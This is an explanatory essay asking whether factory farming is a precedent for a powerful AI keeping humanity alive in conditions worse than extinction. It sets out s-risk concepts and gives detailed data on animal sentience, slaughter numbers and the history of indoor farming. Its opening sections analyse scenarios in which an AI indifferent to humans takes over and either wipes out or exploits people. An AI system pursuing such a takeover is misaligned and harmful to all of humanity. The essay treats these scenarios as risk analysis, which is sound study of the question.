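# Factory farming as a precedent for fates worse than extinction

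## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Factory farming means raising animals at high density, usually indoors, to keep the cost of each unit of meat, milk or eggs as low as possible. The animals exist because people find them useful, and most live in conditions that harm them. Some writers on AI risk see this as a precedent. They worry that a powerful AI with no concern for humans might keep humanity alive in a condition worse than extinction. The best-known version of the comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who spent decades building AI systems modelled on the brain and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told TIME (2023) that AI would get smarter than people and take over, and added, "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken."

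The chicken is an odd choice if the fear is extinction, which Hinton also raised with the magazine, because people have bred chickens in enormous numbers rather than wiping them out. Hinton repeated the line in *Godfather of AI*, a June 2025 episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO, this time to describe life for a species that is no longer the "apex intelligence". That is closer to the worry about survival in bad conditions, but it is still an image, and the reasoning behind it needs to be explained.

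### The argument in steps

One way to set the argument out is as follows.

1. A far more capable agent controls weaker beings that are sentient, which means capable of experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. On farms the capable agent is humanity. Research on animal minds bears on whether the weaker party is sentient, and the number of animals on farms gives the extent of the control.
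2. The agent keeps these beings alive because they are useful, and only for as long as they are (instrumental preservation). The working horse is a good test, since engines took over most of its work. So are insulin, rennet and cultivated meat, where manufacturers have found ways to make a product without the animal that used to supply it.
3. The agent gives the welfare of these beings no weight of its own. An agent like this, if it also pursues its goal effectively, is an indifferent optimizer. It may still feed and doctor its animals when sick ones cost money. The relevant evidence is what farmers did when chickens and pigs moved indoors between the 1920s and the 1960s, and how far the public later objected.
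4. The cheapest way to use these beings harms them. Here the evidence is the caged hen, the crated sow, the fast-growing meat chicken and the farmed fish, together with economists' work on how welfare changes as farms push for more output.
5. Their lives are then worse than no life at all. Facts about injury and pain matter here but cannot settle the question alone, because it also depends on where the zero point of welfare lies.
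6. An AI could stand in this relation to humans. No fact about chickens can establish this. It turns on what such an AI would want, and on whether humans could do anything for it that a machine could not do better.

The harm in step 4 is contingent. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on large-scale future suffering, writes in *A typology of s-risks* (2018) that "it just so happens" that the most efficient way to meet the demand for cheap animal products makes the animals miserable. If contented hens had laid the cheapest eggs, an indifferent farmer would have kept contented hens. So the argument needs some reason to think that the most efficient methods are often harmful, or at least that they would be in the case of humans and AI.

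Other writers who fear AI reject step 2 for humans. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people got rid of most horses once cars arrived. They expect humans to lose their usefulness too, because an AI could get more out of the same matter and energy by rearranging it. On this view, indifference leads to extinction, so the farm is the wrong comparison.

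### Worse than death, worse than extinction, and astronomical

Much of the vocabulary for bad survival comes from work on "s-risks" (suffering risks). Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, begin with the common view that some fates are worse than death for an individual. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. The patients made these judgements in advance, as Sotala and Gloor concede, and people may feel differently once they are in the condition. Stronger evidence comes from people already in such conditions, some of whom choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

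Sotala and Gloor then move from individuals to civilizations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier charted risks by scope and severity, with "hellish" as the step above "terminal", but he gave no concrete outcome for "hellish". In Sotala and Gloor's version, a stolen car is endurable for one person, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is hellish. For the whole world, the matching entries are a thinning ozone layer, extinction, and what they call a "global hellscape".

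To compare a world of suffering people with an empty one they use a deliberately simple count. A predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life scores −1, and never existing scores 0. Sixty happy people and forty unhappy ones then add up to +20. Reverse the proportions and the total is −20, which is below the zero of a world with nobody in it. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome:

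- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have predominantly unhappy lives than have predominantly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones even after adding up everyone who will ever live. Things never improve enough to make up for the bad period.
- In an astronomical suffering outcome, perhaps only a small fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction suffers more than all the beings in Earth's history together.

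A single future can fall under more than one of these. The distinctions matter to ethics. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept a net suffering outcome if it led to a much larger number of happy lives later, but could not accept the pan-generational kind, in which, by definition, later happiness does not outweigh the suffering.

The count is crude because it gives a slightly unhappy life the same weight as a life of torture. A world with fifty-one slightly bad lives and forty-nine wonderful ones therefore scores −2, though many people would surely prefer it to an empty world. The result also depends on who is counted. Sotala and Gloor write of people, but if farmed animals count as well, the Earth may already be in a net suffering outcome, depending on how bad the animals' lives are.

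Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than the Earth has seen in its whole history. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) quotes an older definition, in which s-risks are risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. Under the older definition, someone who already expects a future full of suffering would have to set a higher bar for what counts as an s-risk.

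Three ideas tend to run together in discussions of farming and AI, and it helps to keep them apart.

A life can be worse than death for the one living it, meaning that dying now would be better for them than living through the time that remains. This is a separate question from whether the life as a whole is worth living. A person may have had seventy good years and still prefer death to the last month. For a hen that spends its entire life in one cage, the two questions are nearly the same. They would differ for humans who remembered freedom before an AI took over, but might not for descendants born into captivity.

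A population's existence can be worse than its absence, even if not every life in it is bad. People need this comparison when they speak of a fate worse than extinction. It requires a rule for adding up many lives, such as the +1 and −1 above.

Suffering can be astronomical in scale, which refers only to its amount. A galaxy where most people flourished could still contain astronomical suffering if the minority who suffered numbered in the trillions.

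Today's farms are not an s-risk under Sotala and Gloor's definition, as Baumann notes in a footnote, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Eight billion badly kept humans might not qualify either. They would be fewer than the animals that slaughterhouses kill each year, and current suffering also includes that of wild animals, which Baumann takes to be the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth. To illustrate what "astronomical" means, Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds, more than a quadrillion times the present human population. Human captivity would have to last for an extremely long time, or involve far more people, to approach that scale.

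The case of the eight billion is still serious. If most of their lives were bad, their world would rank below an empty one on the simple count. It would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Baumann sorts futures by whether they are existential risks, s-risks, both or neither, and classes an empty universe as an existential risk but not an s-risk. Permanent captivity on one planet would probably belong in the same category, though its victims might well think an empty universe better. So the farming argument can succeed without showing that an s-risk is likely.

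### Where farming fits among s-risks

Writers on s-risks use factory farming mostly as evidence of how such risks could come about. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, presents the rise of factory farming as a single development that plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. DiGiovanni pairs it with the Industrial Revolution, which sped up economic growth but also led to the suffering of billions of animals. DiGiovanni takes this to show that greater capability can improve life for those who hold it and worsen life for others under their control.

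DiGiovanni follows Baumann in sorting s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks arise when one of the most efficient ways for an agent to reach a goal causes suffering on a huge scale as a side effect. Agential s-risks come from agents who intend the harm, out of sadism, for retribution, or as a tactic in a conflict. Natural s-risks occur without any agent causing them. DiGiovanni's example is wild animal suffering on many planets from hunger, disease and predation. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental because a human project would have caused it.

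Farming belongs with the incidental cases. Baumann calls it "structurally similar" to them but smaller. He says the agents who cause incidental suffering may be indifferent to it, or may prefer to avoid it but be unwilling to make the sacrifice required. Many people who buy cheap eggs are probably reluctant rather than indifferent. This complicates the analogy with an indifferent optimizer, because reluctant agents can change their behaviour when kindness requires less sacrifice. Usage of the terms also varies somewhat. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives farming as an example of incidental harm but lists "indifference to other groups" among the motives behind agential s-risks.

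The precedent therefore has little bearing on cruelty for its own sake or on threats between warring AIs. DiGiovanni also doesn't treat it as a reason to think s-risks are highly probable. The guide describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction, and lists the lack of direct evidence for them among the reasons for doubt.

### What researchers know about animal feelings

The argument requires that animals can feel. Most scientists who work on the question accept that mammals and birds can. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council, which concluded that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of pain. Scientific American reported that a group of scientists and philosophers, who issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024, found "strong scientific support" for aspects of consciousness in birds and mammals,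 and a "realistic possibility" of conscious experience in reptiles, fish and insects.

The case for mammals relies on their close likeness to humans in brain and behaviour. Birds are more distant relatives, so the case for them depends more on experiments. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal with a head movement whether they had seen a stimulus, which was sometimes bright, sometimes very dim and sometimes absent. The crows made mistakes with the dim stimuli, and activity in a brain region that researchers associate with higher cognition in birds matched what the crows reported rather than what the experimenters had shown. That activity seems to reflect the bird's own experience. The result is one line of evidence among several, because the experiment tested crows rather than chickens, and vision rather than pain.

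A contributor to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, called the declaration's wording a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami thinks the signatories rely on a confused concept of consciousness. But he also considers it obvious that animals have sensations, and holds that this alone requires us to treat them humanely, so his objection does little to weaken the farming argument.

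It is harder to tell how an animal feels in a particular barn than whether it can feel at all, and researchers have to infer the answer. Injury and disease are the easiest to record. Inspectors can score the percentage of a flock that is lame, or that has sores on the feet and burns on the leg joints. *Practical Application of the Five Domains Animal Welfare Framework* describes the sores and burns as signs of poor housing that inspectors can easily measure at slaughter. In the analysis of laying hens in *Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals*, damaged plumage, injurious pecking and deaths from pecking wounds together captured as many welfare consequences as a set of six measures.

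An uninjured animal may still be badly off, so researchers also look at behaviour. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, on chickens raised for meat, lists the inability to forage or explore as a welfare problem in its own right, next to bone lesions and heat stress. Some researchers test how much an animal will give up or work to get something. If a hen pushes through a heavy door to reach something, she presumably wants it, and the weight of the door gives some idea of how much.

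Painkillers offer another way to check whether an animal feels pain. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid in the chamber of a tank that they preferred, and they came to avoid that chamber. The same animals developed a lasting preference for the other chamber after a local anaesthetic took effect there. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid did neither. The natural explanation is that the acid caused pain and the anaesthetic relieved it. Similarly, if a lame chicken walks better on a painkiller, it was probably limping because it was in pain.

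The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, combines all these kinds of evidence to estimate how long animals spend in pain. It uses "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including fear and boredom. Its *Pain Intensity Categories* defines four levels of pain by how much the feeling takes over the animal's attention. An animal can ignore Annoying pain most of the time. With Hurtful pain, it can still eat and forage but is less willing to, and ordinary drugs should help. Disabling pain is continuous, prevents nearly all enjoyment and needs stronger drugs. Nobody would willingly tolerate Excruciating pain for more than a few seconds.

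The calculation itself is simple. Analysts take one problem, such as a fracture, and divide its course into stages. Alonso and Schuck-Paim (2021), in *Pain-Track*, introduced the notation for this. For each stage they estimate how long it lasts and how probable each level of pain is, given the evidence. Then, for any one level:

hours for the average animal = share of animals affected × sum over stages of (hours in the stage × probability of that level)

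Suppose an injury has a single stage lasting twenty hours, and the evidence is evenly split between Hurtful and Disabling pain. That gives ten expected hours of each. If 70% of the flock suffer the injury, the average bird has seven hours of each. Analysts repeat this for every problem the animals face, add the results, and divide by output. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Welfare Footprint Framework* gives minutes of Disabling pain per egg as an example of the final figure.

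In an earlier account of the method, the Welfare Footprint Institute acknowledged that nobody can yet validate such estimates directly, and that the probabilities involve subjective judgement. Overlapping problems can also inflate the totals, because the method counts the hours of each problem separately. A hen awake for 6,720 hours of her life, with a constant itch and constant mild discomfort from the temperature, would score 13,440 hours of Annoying pain. The estimates are probably most useful for comparing different ways of keeping animals, since the same method applies to each.

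Even then, the comparison may be inconclusive. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a bird in system A that spends about 1,000 hours in Hurtful pain and a bird in system B that spends about 5 hours in Disabling pain. System B is worse only if an hour of Disabling pain is more than 200 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain, and no experiment has established that ratio. The institute therefore reports each level of pain separately rather than combining them into one score. It also estimates time in pleasure, but does not subtract pain from pleasure because it knows of no agreed way to weigh one against the other. These estimates can help someone decide whether a life is worth living, but that remains a moral judgement.

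## How many animals are kept and killed each year

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, more than ten for every person alive. That total comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on figures that governments send to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The number slaughtered rose 1.85% from 2023, while the human population grew 0.87%.

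Nearly nine in ten of these animals were chickens. Ducks came next, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Faunalytics left ducks out of its charts until 2024 because its analysts had not expected the number to be so large. For most other species, the table below uses the FAO's 2021 figures, as quoted by Green Queen, a food-industry news site. Slaughter figures for land animals have no published margin of error. They exclude animals that die on the farm before slaughter, and some countries do not report every species or every year.

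Far fewer land animals are alive on farms at any one time than are killed each year. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) puts the number alive at about 31 billion.

The FAO reports aquatic animals by weight, so their numbers have to be estimated. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019. The same method, applied to recorded catches of wild fish, gives 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year. *Shrimp* (Romero Waldhorn and Autric, 2022) provides estimates for shrimps and prawns. The best recent figures for insects come from Rethink Priorities, a research group that also made forecasts for 2033. These figures cover only black soldier flies and mealworms, which have attracted most of the investment in insect farming.

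| Animals | Killed in a year (range) | Alive at one time (range) | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | 31 billion | 2024 (killed), 2019 (alive) | Faunalytics; Anthis and Anthis |
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat) | 76.2 billion | 10.1 billion | 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
| Ducks | 4.2 billion | – | 2024 | Faunalytics |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | – | 2021 | Green Queen |
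| Turkeys | 626 million | – | 2021 | Green Queen |
| Sheep | 600 million | – | 2021 | Green Queen |
| Goats | 495 million | – | 2021 | Green Queen |
| Cattle | 322 million | – | 2021 | Green Queen |
| Farmed fish | 124 billion (78–171 billion) | – | 2019 | Mood and colleagues |
| Farmed fish, later estimate | 134 billion (86–181 billion) | 223 billion (180–265 billion) | 2022 | Rethink Priorities |
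| Farmed shrimps | 440 billion (300–620 billion) | 230 billion (150–370 billion) | 2020 | Romero Waldhorn and Autric |
| Farmed insects (two kinds) | 472 billion (51 billion–2.6 trillion) | 38 billion (4–255 billion) | recent | Rethink Priorities |
| Wild fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | not kept | average for 2000–2019 | recorded catches |
| Wild shrimps | 25 trillion (6.5–66 trillion) | not kept | 2020 | Romero Waldhorn and Autric |

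Wild fish and shrimps make up most of the deaths, but they are poor examples of instrumental preservation because nobody keeps them alive for their usefulness. Farming still accounts for some of the catch. Mood and colleagues cite an estimate that fishing fleets caught 0.46 to 1.1 trillion wild fish a year between 2007 and 2016 to make fishmeal and fish oil, and fish farms use about 70% of the world's fishmeal.

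### Turning tonnes into animals

The method for fish and shrimps is a single division:

number of animals = total weight produced ÷ mean weight of one animal

Scottish farmed salmon weighed 5.2 kg on average at slaughter in 2019, so a thousand tonnes was about 192,000 fish. In 2002 the average was 4.1 kg. Using that weight for the 2019 harvest would give about 244,000 fish per thousand tonnes, which is too many by more than a quarter.

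Mood and colleagues repeated this division for each species in each country and added up the results. Few governments publish slaughter weights, so the team searched the internet for phrases such as "harvest size" and "market size". They found usable weights for 91 species, which made up 81% of the tonnage. Official statistics list much of the rest under categories such as "freshwater fishes" without naming a species, so for those the team used an average from other fish.

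The ranges are wide partly because fish of the same species can vary so much in size. Farmers in Thailand raise Nile tilapia to 200–500 g in ponds and to 500–1,000 g in cages. Patchy data also widen the ranges. For American channel catfish, census data gave a minimum weight twice the lowest that the researchers had found elsewhere, which halved the highest estimate of numbers. The range for all species combined is also wide partly because the researchers added all the low estimates to get its lower end and all the high ones to get its upper end. This treats the errors as running in the same direction for every species, when some of them probably cancel out.

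Romero Waldhorn and Autric dealt with this by running simulations that drew values at random from each range. Even so, their estimate for wild shrimps spans a factor of ten. Much of that spread comes from one species, the akiami paste shrimp, which rarely grows longer than 2 cm. Fleets landed 251,093 tonnes of it in 2020, which would be 3.6 trillion animals at 0.07 g each or 50 trillion at 0.005 g each.

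Weight can also mislead about which industry affects more animals. Fishcount's *Wild caught shrimp numbers* reports that farms produced 7.4 million tonnes of shrimps in 2020 and wild fisheries 3.1 million. But on the central estimates, the wild catch contained more than fifty times as many shrimps.

The count of farmed fish also leaves out the many that people don't eat because they die during rearing or farmers feed them live to other fish. The FAO describes a system in which farmers stock 4,500 newly hatched carp to feed each mandarin fish, a predator popular in China. It is unclear whether this is typical. If it is, Mood and colleagues calculate that mandarin fish farming alone uses about 3 trillion young carp, over twenty times the 124 billion fish in their main estimate.

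### Killed in a year and alive at one time

An animal that lives for seven weeks and one that lives for five years each add one to the slaughter count. To see how many are alive at any moment, researchers multiply by lifespan:

number alive at one time ≈ number killed in a year × average lifespan in years

By Rethink Priorities' figures, 76.2 billion broilers die each year and 10.1 billion are alive at any one time, which implies an average life of about 48 days. Each place in a broiler shed therefore holds seven or eight birds in succession over a year.

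Cattle live much longer than broiler chickens, so the gap between their numbers is far smaller among living animals than among those slaughtered. According to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*, which uses figures for 2022, people kill 240 chickens for every cow. Anthis and Anthis put cows at about 1% of all farmed animals, or very roughly 1.4 billion, so perhaps seven broilers are alive for each cow. About as many pigs as cattle are alive at any time, though people slaughter nearly five times as many pigs.

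Aquatic animals and insects also rank differently by annual deaths than by numbers alive. Farmed fish often live for more than a year, so more of them are alive at any moment than die in a year. Farmed insects live for about a month. More of them die each year than farmed shrimps, on the central estimates, but far fewer are alive at any moment than either shrimps or fish.

The number of animals alive at any one time usually better reflects how much time animals spend in farm conditions, which is why Romero Waldhorn and Autric prefer it. The number killed matters more for harms that happen once to each animal, such as painful slaughter.

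Estimates of the number of animals alive at any one time are uncertain, even for chickens. The FAO put the number of chickens alive in 2020 at 33.1 billion, over three times Rethink Priorities' estimate for broilers. Part of the gap arises because the FAO's figure includes laying hens. Rethink Priorities also applied the American slaughter age to the whole world, and birds in many countries probably live longer. It is unclear whether these two factors explain the whole gap.

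### The share kept in factory farms

Anthis and Anthis estimated, in figures published by the Sentience Institute, that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) combines these into an overall share of 94%. The Sentience Institute also puts the US share at 99%, ranging from 74.9% of cows to more than 99.9% of chickens raised for meat.

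The American figure is based on the number of animals on each farm. US regulators call a farm a "concentrated animal feeding operation" if it confines its animals for at least 45 days a year and holds more than a certain number of them. A medium-sized operation has 300 to 999 cows, or 37,500 to 124,999 chickens. The official rules also consider how a farm handles its waste water, because they are meant to control pollution.

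This threshold is a rough proxy for factory farming because it is based on the size of the herd or flock, not the space each animal has. A barn of 500 cows counts the same whether it covers 500 square metres or 2,000, and a shed of 30,000 chickens falls below the threshold even if it is crowded. A steer that grazed for most of the year before going to a feedlot can also count as factory-farmed, which is one reason to treat the figure for cows with caution.

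The global figure is weaker still. It dates from 2019 and relies on numbers from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, whose method Anthis and Anthis describe as unclear. They also had little information about conditions on fish farms. Fish have a large effect on the combined share because the estimate treats all farmed fish as factory-farmed. The share would range from about 88% with the lowest figure for the number of farmed fish to about 97% with the highest. If many fish ponds are uncrowded, the share could be much lower.

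Most farmed land animals probably live in factory farms, though any exact percentage is less certain. Chickens are the great majority of farmed land animals, and they are also the animals farmers are most likely to raise intensively.

### Growth since 1961 and forecasts to 2033

The number of land animals slaughtered each year has risen for most of the period since 1961, when the FAO's figures begin. Population growth explains only part of this rise. Faunalytics notes that slaughter per person has risen steadily for chickens and ducks but has fluctuated for other species. The increase has come mainly from small animals, and it takes many more of them than large animals to supply the same amount of meat.

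Fish farming grew later and faster than the farming of birds and mammals. Between 1990 and 2019, production rose from 9 to 56 million tonnes, and the estimated number of fish killed each year rose from 13 to 124 billion. By Mood and colleagues' central estimate, more farmed fish than farmed birds and mammals were killed for the first time in 2006. Some of the growth may come from better records. China began to report pond loach and some other small species separately only in 2003, and pond loach now account for 14 to 36 billion of the fish killed.

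In 2024 the world's farms produced more than 100 million tonnes of aquatic animals for the first time, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), which cites the FAO's latest review of fisheries. News accounts of that review give different totals for fishing and farming together. UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026) gives 188.2 million tonnes. The FAO's press release, reprinted in Farming News' *FAO* (2026), gives 195 million tonnes of aquatic animals, or 235 million with algae, and JIRCAS (2026), a Japanese agricultural research institute, repeats those totals. The 195 million figure is almost certainly right. It equals the 103 million tonnes from farms plus the 92 million from wild catches. The lower total would leave only 85 million tonnes for wild catches, which have not fallen below 86 million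 since the late 1980s. The 188.2 million figure is also close to the 188.9 million tonnes that the FAO had published for 2023.

The FAO expects 214 million tonnes of aquatic animals by 2034. Rethink Priorities used an earlier forecast by the FAO and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to project numbers for 2033:

- 87 billion broilers killed a year, about 15% more than in 2023.
- 155 billion farmed fish (range 100 to 210 billion), up 16% on the 2022 estimate.
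- 763 billion farmed shrimps (520 billion to 1.1 trillion), up 73% on 2020.
- 4.9 trillion black soldier flies and mealworms (1.8 to 17.3 trillion), roughly ten times the recent figure.

Together these come to 5.9 trillion animals, up from about 1.6 trillion in 2023. Almost all of the increase is in insects, whose numbers are the least certain. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* gives a middle projection of 3.9 trillion insects killed a year by 2030, but companies that had received 37% of the investment had already failed or were struggling. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the ranges are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the growth rates for chickens, fish and shrimps. It is more confident that shrimps will outnumber fish, and that fish will outnumber broilers, than it is in any exact total.

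### Large numbers and good lives

There are about four farmed land animals alive for every human. People kill more farmed fish in a year than the number of humans who have ever lived, which Our World in Data gives as 108 billion.

Farmed species far outnumber some of their wild relatives. The aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred cattle, died out in the seventeenth century, while well over a billion cattle are alive today. This doesn't show that domestication was good for cattle, because a population's size depends on how many animals are born and how long they live, and a farmer can keep both high without making the animals' lives good.

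The number of farmed animals mostly follows demand. After an outbreak of swine fever in 2018 and 2019, farmers across Asia culled their herds and pig slaughter fell sharply. By 2022 it was rising again, because people still wanted pork and farmers bred more pigs to meet that demand. They would have had the same reason to do so whether the pigs were contented or miserable.

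## Chickens and pigs move indoors, 1920s to 1960s

Demand gave farmers a reason to keep more animals, but in 1920 it was not yet practical to keep them indoors all year. Chickens and pigs that never went outside tended to sicken, and many died. Over the next four decades, vitamins, drugs, cheaper feed and machinery gradually removed these obstacles. By the 1960s, farmers could profitably keep chickens in sheds for their whole lives.

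### Vitamin D and the first broiler sheds

Before the 1920s, most American chickens lived in small flocks on family farms. According to Penn State Extension's *History of the Chicken*, families kept the females for eggs and ate the males. Chicks kept inside often developed "leg weakness", a form of rickets in which the bones stay soft and the bird struggles to stand. The problem grew as farmers adopted incubators and heated brooders, which allowed them to hatch large batches of chicks while it was still too cold for the birds to go outside.

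The chicks lacked vitamin D, which they need to absorb calcium. Their skin makes it when exposed to the ultraviolet rays in sunlight, but ordinary window glass blocks most of those rays. *Promoting chick growth by the use of sunlight*, a newspaper report of the period, describes a trial at the state agricultural college in New Jersey. After twelve weeks, a thousand chicks kept behind glass weighed a quarter of a pound each, while chicks of the same age that lived outdoors in direct sun averaged a pound and a half. The outdoor chicks may also have eaten insects and greens, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that light made the difference.

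Cod liver oil, which is rich in vitamin D, provided a better test because a farmer could add it to the feed and change nothing else. Another newspaper notice, *Weak legged chicks*, advised that mash containing 1 to 2% of the oil should correct leg weakness even in chickens that stayed indoors. Feeding experiments at the University of Wisconsin showed that light and vitamin D could substitute for each other. The Wisconsin biochemist Harry Steenbock then found in 1924 that ultraviolet light raises the vitamin D content of food, as Chen recounts in *Steenbock Discovers Sunlight Increases Vitamin D in Food*. This meant that feed could supply the vitamin without fish oil.

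These discoveries removed rickets as a cause of suffering in chicks, but also removed a reason for letting them outdoors. Until then, even a farmer who cared nothing for the birds had to give them sunlight, because they did not grow without it.

The usual commercial example is Cecile Steele (some accounts call her Celia), a farmer's wife in Ocean View, Delaware. In 1923 she ordered 50 chicks to replace laying hens, but the hatchery sent 500 by mistake, and she raised them for meat. Broadkill Blogger's *The 500* (2016) reports that 387 survived, so more than a fifth died. According to a historical marker listed by the Delaware Public Archives, the birds weighed 2¼ pounds at 16 weeks and sold for 62 cents a pound, so the flock brought in roughly $500. The Cape Gazette, a local newspaper, gives the size of the shed as 16 feet by 16 feet. If all the survivors stayed in it to the end, each had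 floor space about the size of a sheet of A4 paper.

Steele raised 1,000 chicks the next year, when the price had dropped to 50 cents, and 26,000 in 1928. By then the surrounding region had 500 broiler growers. According to the history writer Dave Tabler, her son later recalled that raising chickens solely indoors was a brand-new idea. The change was gradual, though, and a photograph of typical 1920s chicken houses shows birds roaming outside. Steele's flock is better evidence that broilers were profitable than of the effect of vitamins, because it is unclear how much she relied on cod liver oil.

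### Soya, vitamin B12 and the antibiotic growth effect

A chick that never goes outside depends entirely on its feed. In the American Midwest the cheapest feed was maize and soya, but animals grew poorly when all their protein came from plants. Adding fishmeal, cow manure or chicken manure helped, and nutritionists called the unknown ingredient responsible the "animal protein factor". Kirchhelle (2020) explains in *Pyrrhic Progress*, a history of antibiotics in farming, that the search for it became urgent when the Second World War cut off imports of animal protein from Japan and Norway.

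In 1948 researchers in the United States and Britain isolated vitamin B12 and identified it as the factor. Chicks need only 15 to 30 micrograms per kilogram of feed, so 30 grams is enough for a thousand tonnes. The drug company Merck found that the microbe it used to make the antibiotic streptomycin also produced B12. The waste from making the drug still contained plenty of the vitamin, and farmers could feed this waste directly to animals.

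Thomas Jukes and Robert Stokstad wondered whether the same was true of waste from aureomycin, an antibiotic made by their employer, Lederle Laboratories. Over Christmas 1948 they fed chicks a poor diet, 75% of it soya meal, and gave some of them the sterilised aureomycin culture. These chicks grew faster than those given purified B12, so the culture had to contain something besides the vitamin. Lederle needed the culture to make medicine and refused to supply more, so the two men worked with leftovers and at one point dug waste out of the company dump.

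They then tested the effect with several diets, using about a dozen chicks in most groups. Every diet contained enough B12 that extra B12 could not explain a difference. The table gives average weights after 25 days. The form and dose of the aureomycin product varied between trials.

| Main protein in the feed | With B12 only | With B12 and an aureomycin product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish meal | 295 g | 344 g | 17% |
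| Cottonseed meal | 185 g | 216 g | 17% |
| Peanut meal | 240 g | 288 g | 20% |
| Soya meal | 281 g | 360 g | 28% |
| Purified soya protein | 229 g | 330 g | 44% |

Pure crystals of aureomycin also made chicks grow faster, at doses as low as 25 milligrams per kilogram of feed. But the culture still worked after the researchers destroyed the antibiotic in it with alkali, so the antibiotic was probably not the whole explanation.

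Jukes and Stokstad suspected that aureomycin worked by acting on microbes, because sulfa drugs, streptomycin and certain arsenic compounds had similar effects despite being chemically very different. Other researchers proposed that it cleared up a hidden infection or suppressed bacteria in the gut. Jukes and Stokstad had seen no infections in their birds, but they could have missed mild ones.

The announcement in 1950 set off a rush for the new feeds. Kirchhelle doubts the quality of the early research. Many trials were short, used few animals, and produced too little data to test for statistical significance, and researchers in other countries could not reproduce the results. The effect appeared on every diet in the table, so it was probably not due to chance in those chicks. But if antibiotics worked by suppressing infection, cleaner farms may have benefited less.

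By mid-1951 antibiotics were standard in American feed for broilers and turkeys. Lederle had at first avoided licensing by selling its product as animal protein factor with an extra growth factor, which it described only vaguely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set dosage rules in 1951, initially recommending up to 50 grams of antibiotic per ton of feed. That year farms used 110,000 kilograms of antibiotics for purposes other than treating disease, about 16% of all antibiotics sold in the country.

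### Growth promotion and disease control

Growth promotion means feeding healthy animals low daily doses of antibiotics so that they gain weight faster on the same feed. Disease control means giving larger doses to treat sick animals or to protect a group in which infection is likely to spread. Growth promotion makes meat cheaper whether or not the animals live in a crowded shed. Disease control is more closely linked to confinement, because infections pass easily between animals that share air, litter and droppings.

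Drugs for disease control came first. Coccidiosis, a gut infection, could devastate a flock. In 1939 P. Philip Levine, a vet at Cornell University, reported that a sulfa drug worked against it. In 1948 a related drug, sulfaquinoxaline, became the first antibiotic product officially approved for animal feed. Poultry farmers could now medicate a whole flock at once, often without a vet.

In practice, the two uses soon became hard to separate. Industry-funded trials encouraged farmers to exceed the recommended dose, and the higher doses also prevented and treated disease. A farmer who bought medicated feed in 1955 may not have known, or cared, how much of the benefit came from controlling disease. This makes it hard to say how much crowding the drugs allowed.

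### Light, machinery and contracts

Electricity removed other limits. Only about one American farm in ten had mains power in the mid-1930s, but most had it by the early 1950s. Hens lay fewer eggs as the days shorten, so a lamp in the henhouse kept them laying through the winter. Fans removed damp air and ammonia from the droppings. Mechanical feeders carried mash along a trough past the birds, so one person could look after a much larger flock.

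Saving labour was a large part of the appeal. British farmers who brought pigs indoors between the wars said the animals needed less work than pigs in outdoor huts. They said the pigs also ate less, because they exercised less and slept more. At Purdue University's Work Simplification Laboratory, Damon Catron spent the war years researching ways to produce pork with less grain, protein and labour. American farmers usually had pigs born in spring, fattened them on pasture, and sent them to slaughter before winter, which flooded the market and lowered the price. Catron wanted to take pigs off pasture and move them through separate indoor stages all year round, like cars on an assembly line. Most American pigs still lived partly or wholly outdoors at the time, and many farmers saw no reason to replace a cheap system with an expensive building.

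Contracts helped to finance chicken farming. Under a typical contract, a company owns the chicks and supplies the feed, while the farmer provides the shed and the work. Penn State Extension dates the spread of this kind of integration to the late 1950s and early 1960s. Integration moved many decisions about the birds, such as what they ate and when they went to slaughter, from the farmer to a company that dealt in thousands of flocks. Output per bird also kept rising, largely through breeding. By 1989, according to the Delaware marker, growers produced birds twice as heavy as Steele's in half the time.

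### How far inventions explain confinement

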